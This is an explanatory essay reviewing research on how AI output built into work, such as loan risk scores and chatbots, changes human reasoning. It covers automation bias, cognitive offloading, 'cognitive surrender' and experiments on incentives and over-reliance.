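# How AI built into existing work can change human reasoning

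## What it means to hand part of a task to a machine

Many organisations now add AI systems to jobs that people already did without them. A bank shows its loan officers a model's estimate of default risk. A hospital runs scans through an image classifier before a radiologist opens them. In both cases a person still makes the final judgement, or at least signs it off. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have asked how the added system affects that person's thinking.

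One familiar effect of handing part of a task to a machine is that people accept its output because checking it is tedious. Seeing the output may also change how someone reasons, even if she checks it diligently. She might search in different places, arrive at a different number, or feel surer than she should. "Changed reasoning" means a difference in what a person attends to, estimates, weighs or feels sure of that results from seeing AI output rather than from skipping the work.

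### Offloading, over-reliance and automation bias

People have always used things outside the head to save mental effort. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the usual definition of this offloading as taking a physical action to make a task less mentally demanding. Its examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The definition doesn't treat offloading as good or bad, and it also covers writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot to summarise a contract.

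Over-reliance, by contrast, is a critical term for following an AI output when the person would have done better not to. Frequent agreement with a system is not enough to show over-reliance. If a loan officer is right seven times in ten on her own and the model is right nine times in ten, she should agree with it often, and following it will sometimes lead her into an error she could not have foreseen. People can also rely on a machine too little. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers steered in detail because a failure would have cost so much, leaving some of the rovers' abilities unused.

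Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the automation missed, instead of checking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the user follows the system's cue, or its lack of one, without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, she knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. A loan officer who defers to a bad score without opening the applicant's payslips shows the weak form. One who has read them, noticed a steady salary, and still defers to the score shows the strong form. Putting the payslips at the top of the screen might help the first officer, but the second has already read them.

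### What building the output into the job adds

Someone using a calculator decides when to use it and usually knows what she wants from it. When a firm builds an AI system into a workflow, the output appears by default, often before the person has formed a view, which leaves her with no estimate of her own to compare it with. Her job also changes from producing an answer to checking one.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described those demands in industrial control rooms in 1983. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate the "ironies" she found there. A company installs automation because it does the job more reliably than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. The monitoring also requires skill, since an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

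Some errors are hard for even a skilled checker to catch. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes automation that acts correctly on its model of the world when that model doesn't match the world. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults might calculate correctly from an applicant's employment record, even though the employer closed last week. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal this, so the loan officer has to know about the closure from a source other than the screen.

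Checking the machine's work also takes time. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, read more than 120 articles by designers of digital products, along with 62 Reddit posts and their comments, to learn what designers expected from generative AI. Most writers were positive and looked forward to being rid of repetitive work. But one commenter wrote that "having to verify feels like the 'saves time' argument goes out the window". These are opinions that people chose to post, not measurements, so they show that practitioners have noticed that checking takes time but not how much time it takes.

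### The assumption that only one step changes

Designers who add an AI system to a job often assume that the machine can take over one step without changing the others. This assumption has a long history in engineering. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed 11 statements about what humans and machines each did better. According to the list, humans were better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines were better at fast responses, routine repetition and computation. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

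The assumption that machines simply substitute for human abilities understandably appeals to managers. If assessing an application takes an hour, including twenty minutes to estimate risk, then on this assumption a model that estimates risk instantly should save twenty minutes. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) cites evidence that the assumption remains common, even in workplaces with a reputation for advanced automation.

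Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject it as the "substitution myth". They argue that the list wrongly assumes people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Giving a computer the work it is good at creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, often ones that nobody anticipated. Automation therefore changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should ask how people and machines can get along instead of who does what.

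Hollnagel and Dekker retell a study of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. As delivered, the display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and opened that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. The monitor took over some of the watching but also created a new set-up job.

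Bradshaw and colleagues compare each expected benefit of automation with what people have actually experienced. Handing work to a machine creates new mental work, often at a bad moment. A display meant to focus attention on the correct answer gives people another thing to track. They also cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, which says that when an improvement creates slack, organisations use it to demand more. At the bank, the twenty minutes saved would go to processing more applications per day, leaving the officer no more time for checking than before.

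The argument has critics. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reply that the list describes fairly well what engineers do in fact automate. Theories of human–machine partnership, they say, cannot tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test. They also point out that the 1951 report was less naive than its reputation. It warned against assuming that people could take over when a machine broke down, and it predicted that pilots who leaned on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill. (Fitts was less loyal to the list, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".)

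These replies weaken Dekker and Woods's advice more than their diagnosis. A bank needs a way to decide whether to buy the model, and "make them get along" gives it little guidance. But de Winter and Dodou agree that automation changes the nature of human work in ways designers fail to foresee. The substitution argument is still vague. It gives a reason to expect some change in the officer's thinking, but not the direction or size of that change, and much of its evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and operating theatres. Experiments are needed to find out whether a risk score or a chatbot alters judgement, and how.

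### The view that person and tool think together

Some philosophers accept that tools change thinking and see nothing wrong with it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind" that a mind can extend beyond the skull. *From computers to cultivation* explains two principles that support this idea. Under the parity principle, an outside resource counts as part of the cognitive system while it does the same job as a process in the brain. The complementarity principle covers resources that do something the brain does badly, such as pencil and paper for multiplying two very large numbers.

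*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* notes that theorists of "embedded" cognition agree that the mind depends heavily on its surroundings but deny that a notebook is literally part of the mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes distributed cognition, a neighbouring tradition, as the study of how people, objects and established practices divide mental work, rather than of where one individual's mind ends.

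Clark (2025) applies the older view to current systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* and holds that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. But in an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark says outside information counts as part of the mind only if it is "properly integrated" with what the person already knows. He expects people to get used to this with personalised AI.

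On the extended-mind view, the fact that the loan officer thinks differently with the model than without it is no more alarming, by itself, than the fact that an accountant thinks differently with a spreadsheet. Anyone who calls the change harmful has to say what got worse. This seems right, though the model is only partly comparable to pencil and paper. Someone using paper writes down intermediate results she worked out herself, while the loan officer receives a finished risk score and may have no way to see how the model reached it. That makes proper integration harder to achieve.

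What would count as getting worse? Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures that fit the question. One compares the pair with the better of its two members:

(performance together − best performance alone) ÷ best performance alone

Suppose the officer decides correctly in 70% of cases, the model in 80%, and the two together in 78%. The bank sees an eight-point improvement over the officer working alone, but the measure comes to (78 − 80) ÷ 80, or −0.025, because the pair does slightly worse than the model alone. Another of Di Santi and Florida's measures tracks how well the officer performs without the AI. It divides the change in her unaided score by the time between two tests, so a negative figure means she is losing ability. These definitions are useful, but Di Santi and Florida tried them only on simulated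 agents, so what happens to real loan officers remains unknown.

A decline in unaided performance would also need careful interpretation, because it could reflect a weaker skill rather than a weaker basic capacity. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko that distinguishes learned skills, such as flying an aeroplane or doing algebra, from basic capacities, such as working memory. The reviewers expect skills to decay without practice but think basic capacities are much harder to change. An officer could therefore get worse at assessing loans without becoming less intelligent.

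### Five steps in a judgement

"Thinking differently" is too vague to test. Splitting a judgement into five steps makes the change easier to study, because AI output could affect any one step without affecting the others.

1. **Looking for evidence.** The officer decides which documents to open and what to ask the applicant. A high score on the screen may send her looking for trouble.
2. **Estimating.** She settles on how likely default is. A number she has already seen may pull her own towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.
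3. **Weighing the estimate against other aims.** The bank wants to avoid losses, but it also wants to lend, and the applicant needs the money. She has to decide how much risk is too much.
4. **Deciding whether she knows enough.** She can answer now, ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. How sure she must feel before she answers is her answering threshold. Whether that feeling deserves trust depends on her calibration, which is how well her confidence matches how often she is right.
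5. **Carrying something into the next case.** She may keep a habit, a belief about which applicants are risky, or a skill that is a little rustier than last month.

Real judgements loop back, of course. An officer who feels unsure at the fourth step returns to the first.

### One rejected loan, three possible causes

A hypothetical example shows why the steps need to be separated. A loan officer reads an application and puts the risk of default at 30%. She rejects applicants above 35%, so she is about to approve this one. Then she sees the AI's estimate of 50% and rejects the application.

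She could have reached that decision in at least three ways. She may have copied the 50%, or averaged the two figures to get 40%. Or she may have kept her 30% but become more cautious about lending after seeing such an alarming number, so that her cutoff fell to 25%. The table adds two later applicants, assuming she continues in the same way.

| What she does | Her final estimate | Her cutoff | This applicant | Later applicant: she thinks 28%, AI output 28% | Later applicant: she thinks 30%, AI output 38% |
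|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 50% | 35% | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Averages the two | 40% | 35% | Reject | Approve | Approve (at 34%) |
| Keeps her estimate, lowers her cutoff | 30% | 25% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The first decision is the same in every row, but the later ones differ. A standard measure called weight of advice captures part of this difference. It is the distance a person moved from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the full distance between the two. Copying gives (50 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), which is 1, and averaging gives 0.5. Lowering the cutoff gives 0, the same score as ignoring the AI, even though the AI's output reversed her decision.

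With that last change, the officer has in effect rewritten the bank's lending policy, and she may not know it. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default costs it L, lending breaks even when the risk of default equals G ÷ (G + L). A cutoff of 35% makes sense if a default costs about 1.9 times what a repaid loan earns, and a cutoff of 25% makes sense if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. Experimenters have looked for this kind of shift in simulated pretrial and loan decisions.

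The remedies differ as well. If she copied the model because checking took more effort than it seemed worth, which is the effort-saving account of over-reliance, the bank can make checking quicker or reward it. If she copied it because she believes it is better than she is, she needs its track record, and she may turn out to be right. If she averaged her estimate with the model's, she also needs information about error rates, because averaging is sensible when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. None of this would help if she lowered her cutoff, because her estimate never moved. The bank would have to set the cutoff itself and ask her only for the estimate, or at least record the two separately, because a file containing only "rejected" fits all three explanations.

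## Relying on AI to save effort

The simplest explanation for why people follow bad AI output is that checking it takes effort. On this account, a loan officer who accepts a risk score without opening the applicant's file has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the file is too unlikely to change her mind to justify the effort. She still knows how to assess a loan, and would assess this one as she always has if someone gave her a reason to. If that is all that happens, the bank need not worry that the score has changed how she judges loans.

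### When a check is worth making

How much a check is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely the check is to catch a mistake, and what an uncaught mistake costs:

value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Suppose the bank's model errs on 5% of applications, a check catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error costs 200. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 200, or 6. If the officer's time for each check costs 5, she should check, for a net gain of only 1.

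Now the vendor improves the model, and the error rate drops to 2%. Each check saves 2.40 on average but still costs 5, so the bank loses 2.60 on each one she makes. Over 1,000 applications, checking everything would cost 5,000 and catch 12 of the 20 errors, saving 2,400. The bank would do better to skip the checks and let all 20 errors through. With these figures, checking loses money once the error rate falls below about 4.2%.

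Accepting AI answers without checking them is not always over-reliance, but researchers usually measure over-reliance in experiments as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. An officer who sensibly stopped checking the improved model would score 100%. The measure is good for comparing two versions of a screen, but a high score doesn't prove that people relied on the AI too much.

The average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose the model errs on 2% of applications overall, but on 11% of the tenth that come from people with unusual jobs and on 1% of the rest. Checking an unusual application is then worth 13.20, and checking an ordinary one 1.20. If the officer can tell them apart, she should check only the unusual ones.

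A bad loan may also matter less to her than to the bank. If it costs the bank 200 but only means an awkward meeting for her, which she would pay 20 to avoid, then even at the 5% error rate a check is worth 0.60 to her. She will skip checks that the bank would want her to make, and this will be the right choice given what she stands to lose.

### Mazes, explanations and rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to rely on an AI. In their framework, a person either engages with the task, by doing it herself or verifying the AI's answer, or simply relies on the AI, depending on which seems to offer more benefit for the effort.

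Designers had hoped that people would spot an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers, but earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because reading the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

Five studies with 731 people recruited online used mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. In most of the studies, its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

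The first study varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50) but made no detectable difference in the easy ones, where people could readily find the exit themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one, which they thought was because those mazes weren't hard enough.

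Next, the researchers made the route more laborious to use by replacing the highlighted line with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which participants had to follow across the maze square by square. These participants over-relied on the AI more than those who saw the line, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers made the highlighted line easier to check by turning it blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

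In the fourth study, 114 people solving the hardest mazes earned one cent per correct answer for half of the session and 50 cents for the other half. They over-relied on the AI less when the rate was 50 cents. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance more than the fifty-fold rise in pay did (by 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model). Employers might consider this when choosing between offering a bonus and improving what the screen shows, though solving a maze is very different from work such as assessing a loan application.

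Finally, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 and changed after each choice, so that after five rounds it was close to the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up more credits when an explanation saved them more work, about 17 more in medium mazes than in easy ones and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

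These results are good evidence that effort affects reliance, but some of them can be explained another way. A person in a huge maze may trace the route carefully, lose her place and accept the AI's exit. She counts as over-relying even though she never decided to save effort. The payment study is less open to this objection, because a bonus gives people a reason to try harder without making the maze easier.

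The explanations were also unusually good, since each wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A credit model's explanation is more likely to list the factors that weighed most in the score, such as income or length of employment. A loan officer can read that list carefully and still not know whether the score is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also mention clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence of clinical validation. In terms of the calculation, those clinicians wanted to know the error rate, which is often more useful.

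### When attention is somewhere else

People sometimes fail to notice things they meant to check, which the calculation leaves out because it treats checking as a choice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and on automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

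Research has found that people become complacent about automation when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An officer who is answering the phone and chasing a missing signature has little attention left to check a score that is nearly always fine. Experts are prone to this as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

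This account is compatible with effort-saving, since a busy person has good reason to focus on work the machine isn't already handling well. But she may not have chosen to skip the check. She may open the payslips and look at them without noticing that the last one is four months old. In the calculation, this lowers the share of errors she catches. If distraction cuts that share from 60% to 40%, the value of a check at the 5% error rate falls from 6 to 4, which is less than its cost. The bank might then do more good by reducing distractions, such as the phone on her desk, than by paying her a bonus.

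### The reasons workers give

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 times they had used it, and said whether they had thought critically each time and why. They reported doing so about 59% of the time, for example by comparing an answer with an outside source or by testing code.

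Many of the respondents' reasons for not checking AI output correspond to a term in the calculation of whether a check is worthwhile. Fifty-five described tasks so trivial that a mistake would have done little harm. Forty-four said they lacked time. One, who worked in sales and had a daily quota, used AI to save time and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject, so a check would have caught few errors. The most common reason, given by 83 respondents, was trust in the AI or reliance on it, which amounts to believing, perhaps wrongly, that its error rate is low. Eleven said that checking was not their job, including a writer of marketing copy whose colleagues verified and rewrote it.

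Lee and colleagues also found that the odds that a respondent reported thinking critically on a given occasion roughly halved with each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the AI's ability to do the task. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in the respondent's own ability to do it. General trust in generative AI made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task. This fits the idea that people judge case by case whether checking is worthwhile.

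Respondents usually said that AI had made the thinking easier. They reported less effort in understanding and organising information on 79% of the occasions where the question applied, and less effort in evaluating and checking the quality of work on 55%. On about 16% of occasions, they said evaluation took more effort than it would have without AI.

Lee and colleagues give four possible meanings of a report of "less effort". The respondent may have thought just as much but with help, handed the thinking to the AI, done less thinking overall, or confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. The survey can't distinguish between these, so its figures don't prove that people are thinking less. Nobody assessed the work either, so nobody knows whether it was worse when respondents didn't think critically.

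Self-reports are good evidence of the reasons people recognise and are willing to give, but poor evidence of cause. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, but people who seldom check also find few mistakes, which gives them little reason to lose confidence. Surveys will also miss the lapses that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, because people can't report what they failed to notice.

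### Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that saving effort does not fully explain why people rely on AI. They start from psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and add System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. A person can use System 3 to support her own deliberation. She can also let it replace deliberation and adopt the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender.

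Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, a term they use only when the person stays in charge of the reasoning. Surrender, they write, "reflects a reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving". Because the AI's answer is fluent and sounds confident, people treat it as authoritative, and the doubt that would normally prompt them to think harder never arises. Shaw and Nave don't think surrender is always foolish, since it can be best to defer to a system that is better than you.

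Three experiments tested the theory on a total of 1,372 people, including those in a small online replication of the first experiment. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

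Some participants had a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question. They could ignore it or ask it anything, but hidden instructions controlled its answers about the puzzle on the screen. On some questions, chosen at random, it gave the right answer, and on the others it gave the tempting wrong one, each time with a short, confident explanation. Because the choice was random, any difference in accuracy between the two sets of questions must come from the chatbot's answers and not from the people or the puzzles.

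In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

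Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence by almost 12 points, from 65.3% without it to 77.0% with it. If the chatbot was right about half of the time, accuracy with it averaged about 51%, only five or six points higher than without it.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question, while the others had unlimited time. On questions without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% for the hurried group and 46.9% for the others. When the chatbot was available, the hurried group opened it slightly less often (on 49.9% of questions against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. Saving effort could still explain why people rely on AI, even though time pressure did not increase their reliance, because typing a question to a chatbot and reading the reply also takes time.

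### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, which bears most directly on effort, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been correct. The rest got no bonus and no feedback. Among people who had opened the chat, those who got payment and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so payment and feedback did not make them suspicious of everything it said.

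Even so, when people asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, they followed it more than half the time. The accuracy figures below cover all participants and include questions on which they didn't open the chat.

| | No chatbot on this question | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

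Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, but the accuracy gap between questions where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong narrowed only slightly, from 37.8 points to 35.5. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the group without payment and 18.7 points in the group with it. These two figures are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave conclude that motivation can weaken surrender but not remove it. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the research to managers, reports the researchers' view that System 3 now matters as much in decisions as intuition and deliberation, a claim too broad to establish with seven puzzles.

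### Does surrender go beyond saving effort?

The gap persisted even when people were paid to be right, which is the main evidence that they weren't following the chatbot only to save effort. If they had been, the payment should have led them to do the work. But there are several reasons to doubt that the experiment settles the question.

Payment and feedback were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them changed people's behaviour. Payment should work by raising the cost of an error, and feedback by showing people how often the chatbot is wrong. Most people probably began with too favourable a view of it, since chatbots outside the laboratory do not give wrong answers on purpose. Both changes make checking more worthwhile, so the effort-saving account also predicts more rejections.

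The sums were also small, so it would not be surprising if participants didn't check the chatbot's answers by hand. Suppose a participant has worked out that the chatbot is wrong half the time, and suppose a check would catch 60% of its mistakes. Leaving the lottery aside, checking is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 cents, or 6 cents. At $12 an hour, the rate Vasconcelos and colleagues paid for most of their mazes, that is the pay for 18 seconds of work. If she still believes the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth the pay for about two seconds.

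Shaw and Nave have a fair reply to this. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on the question without a chatbot by about 22 points, so the rewards were evidently large enough to make people think. One would expect the same people to think as hard when a chatbot gave them a wrong answer. Saving effort could still explain why they didn't. Careful thought is the only way to improve on a first guess without a chatbot, but with one it helps only when the chatbot is wrong, so the same 20-cent reward gives people less reason to think carefully. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

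Some of the evidence also depends on how much people chose to use the chatbot. Shaw and Nave separate "AI-Users", who opened the chat at least twice, from "Independents", who opened it once or never. AI-Users' accuracy was about 50 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, and about 44 points higher when they received payment and feedback. The chatbot's answers caused this gap among AI-Users, because chance decided which answers were wrong. The contrast with Independents is harder to interpret. In the second experiment, AI-Users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so they might have done worse than Independents on these puzzles even without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave's finding that accuracy depends more on the chatbot's quality the more a person uses it is hard to interpret for the same reason.

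A deeper difficulty is that Shaw and Nave inferred surrender rather than observing it. They counted a case as surrender whenever a participant opened the chat, got a wrong answer and gave it as her own. Across the pooled experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. In another 19.7%, the participant rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, which they counted as offloading even though she had done the work herself. The surrender count includes people who examined the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw. It also includes people who had already thought of "10 cents" before the chatbot gave the same answer. There must have been many of them, since people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers did do harm, since accuracy fell below that of people without a chatbot, but the fall was much smaller than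 73%.

Knowing which people surrendered doesn't help decide between the accounts. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. The same pattern would appear if people were relying on AI to save effort, because people who trust the chatbot expect fewer errors, people who are quick at puzzles catch more of them, and people who like thinking find checking less of a chore.

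The rise in confidence is harder to explain as saved effort. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should remain somewhat unsure of the answer. Shaw and Nave's participants felt surer, which suggests that many did not think they were taking a shortcut. They may have surrendered in the full sense, or they may have reasonably concluded that a chatbot that is usually good at puzzles had probably got this one right.

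Shaw and Nave have therefore shown that many people will adopt a chatbot's confident wrong answer, and that a modest reward combined with feedback roughly doubles how often they reject it, but not that a separate mental process is responsible. A better test would vary payment and feedback independently and pay enough to make a minute's thought clearly worthwhile. If people still accepted the chatbot's answers when they knew how often it was wrong, and when checking was easy and well paid, saving effort would no longer be a good explanation.

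## How experiments separate saved effort from changed reasoning

Suppose a loan officer wrongly rejects an applicant after seeing an AI's estimate of a 50% chance of default. She may never have opened the file. Or she may have read all of it and let the AI's estimate pull her own up from 30% to 40%. To tell these mistakes apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect only one of them, or record more than the decision.

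### Ruling out justified deference

Following the AI needs to be explained by saved effort or changed reasoning only if it was a mistake, and frequent agreement alone doesn't show that it was. Looking only at cases where the AI was wrong isn't enough either, because those cases may be hard for everyone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working without assistance also did worse on the items the model got wrong.

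Researchers can get around this by controlling when the AI errs, as Shaw and Nave did when they randomly chose the puzzles on which their chatbot was wrong. They can then use a comparison group without the AI to see how often people would have made the same mistake anyway.

Experiments should also count the good advice that people reject, because a study that counted only accepted errors would favour any change that made people suspicious of all advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts its items into four groups, according to whether the AI's suggestions were right and whether most people ended up right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images. It tested three remedies for over-reliance, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting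 that showed where the AI was uncertain. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

Participants who expect an AI to be reliable have good reason to follow it, even when researchers control its errors. Researchers can tell participants the true error rate or let them learn it in practice rounds. They can also replace the AI's output with an uninformative number, such as one derived from a phone number, so that participants have no good reason to follow it.

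### Five tests and what can mislead

| Test | If people are saving effort | If the output changes their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Show the output without being asked for it | People who meant to do the work answer as before | Their answers move too |
| Compare decisions at equal estimates | The same estimate leads to the same decision, with or without the AI | The decision differs although the estimate is the same |
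| Measure time and evidence consulted | Less time, fewer documents, and most errors where people looked least | As much work as before, but a different answer or different documents |
| Take the AI away and test again | Performance returns to its old level | Some of the shift carries over to new cases |
| Raise the reward for accuracy | More checking and fewer errors | More effort, but the error remains |

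When the AI is optional, the people who consult it may be those who most wanted to avoid the work. A reward can also change who sees the AI's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake. Showing everyone the answer removes the choice of whether to consult the AI, but it also makes it easier for people who want a shortcut to take one. The test is more informative if people do the work and record an estimate before they see the answer.

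Comparing decisions made with and without a score at equal risk estimates can reveal a lowered cutoff, and Green and Chen used this approach in simulated pretrial and loan decisions. It would miss anchoring, because an anchored officer changes her estimate and then applies her usual cutoff. The comparison also depends on honest and precise estimates. If an officer writes down 30% but privately believes 40%, she will seem more cautious when only her estimate has changed. The cases must also match. An officer who says 30% after seeing a score of 50% may be judging a stronger application than one who says 30% unaided.

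Time spent on a task is an imperfect measure of thought, because people may leave a document open without reading it or quickly find what they need. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that suggestions sometimes helped by drawing people's attention to the relevant part of a long text, which made the answer easier to verify. In those cases, the AI both saved effort and changed what people looked at. Other suggestions distracted people from careful reasoning. Measuring time would not help distinguish these cases, but recording which passages people read would.

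Removing the AI doesn't always give a clear result. An officer whose estimate the AI pulled towards 50% in the morning may judge an afternoon applicant well without a score, so a full recovery doesn't rule out changed reasoning. Saved effort can also cause a lasting decline, because someone who skips the work for a year gets out of practice. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group that did the same cases without the AI, and researchers have to specify which effects they expect to persist. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports, for example, that conversations with an AI changed what people believed but didn't give them a lasting skill at spotting falsehoods.

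### What a failed reward proves

People who are saving effort may sensibly follow an AI that is slightly less accurate than they are, and a larger reward for accuracy should make them follow it less. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) develops a formal model of this kind of over-reliance.

In practice, rewards for accuracy sometimes fail to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* offered its participants a bonus for accuracy. Among those without AI assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the items that the model got wrong, a barely statistically significant difference. Among those with assistance, it did not detectably reduce over-reliance. Research on much larger rewards gives reason for caution before concluding that the AI had changed how they reasoned.

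Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi to see whether very high stakes remove four familiar errors of judgement, none involving AI. Each student first answered two questions about one type of problem with no bonus. For a second type, a correct answer could earn either a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or a high bonus of 13,000, assigned at random. The high bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

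Students worked on four types of problem. In the first, they interpreted a positive test result for a disease, which tested whether they ignored how rare the disease is. In the second, they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The third type consisted of puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat and ball. The fourth tested anchoring. Each student calculated a number from a phone number and a year of birth, and the result was 19 or 20 for some students and 80 or 81 for others. They then answered questions such as whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and how many minutes it takes.

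The high bonus made students try harder. They spent 39% longer on each question than students with the standard bonus, and 24% longer on the anchoring questions. But the anchor influenced both groups about equally. An anchor 10 points higher raised the average estimate by 4.9 points with the standard bonus and by about 5.1 with the high bonus. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved significantly, from 38% correct to about 48%. This is a smaller gain than Shaw and Nave got from 20 cents plus feedback, which suggests that the feedback mattered in their experiment, though the participants were different. Economists and students who were asked for forecasts had expected the high bonus to improve performance by about 25% on average compared with the standard bonus.

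Enke and colleagues conclude that many of these errors come from lacking "the right way of looking at the problem" rather than lack of effort. Within each pay level, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

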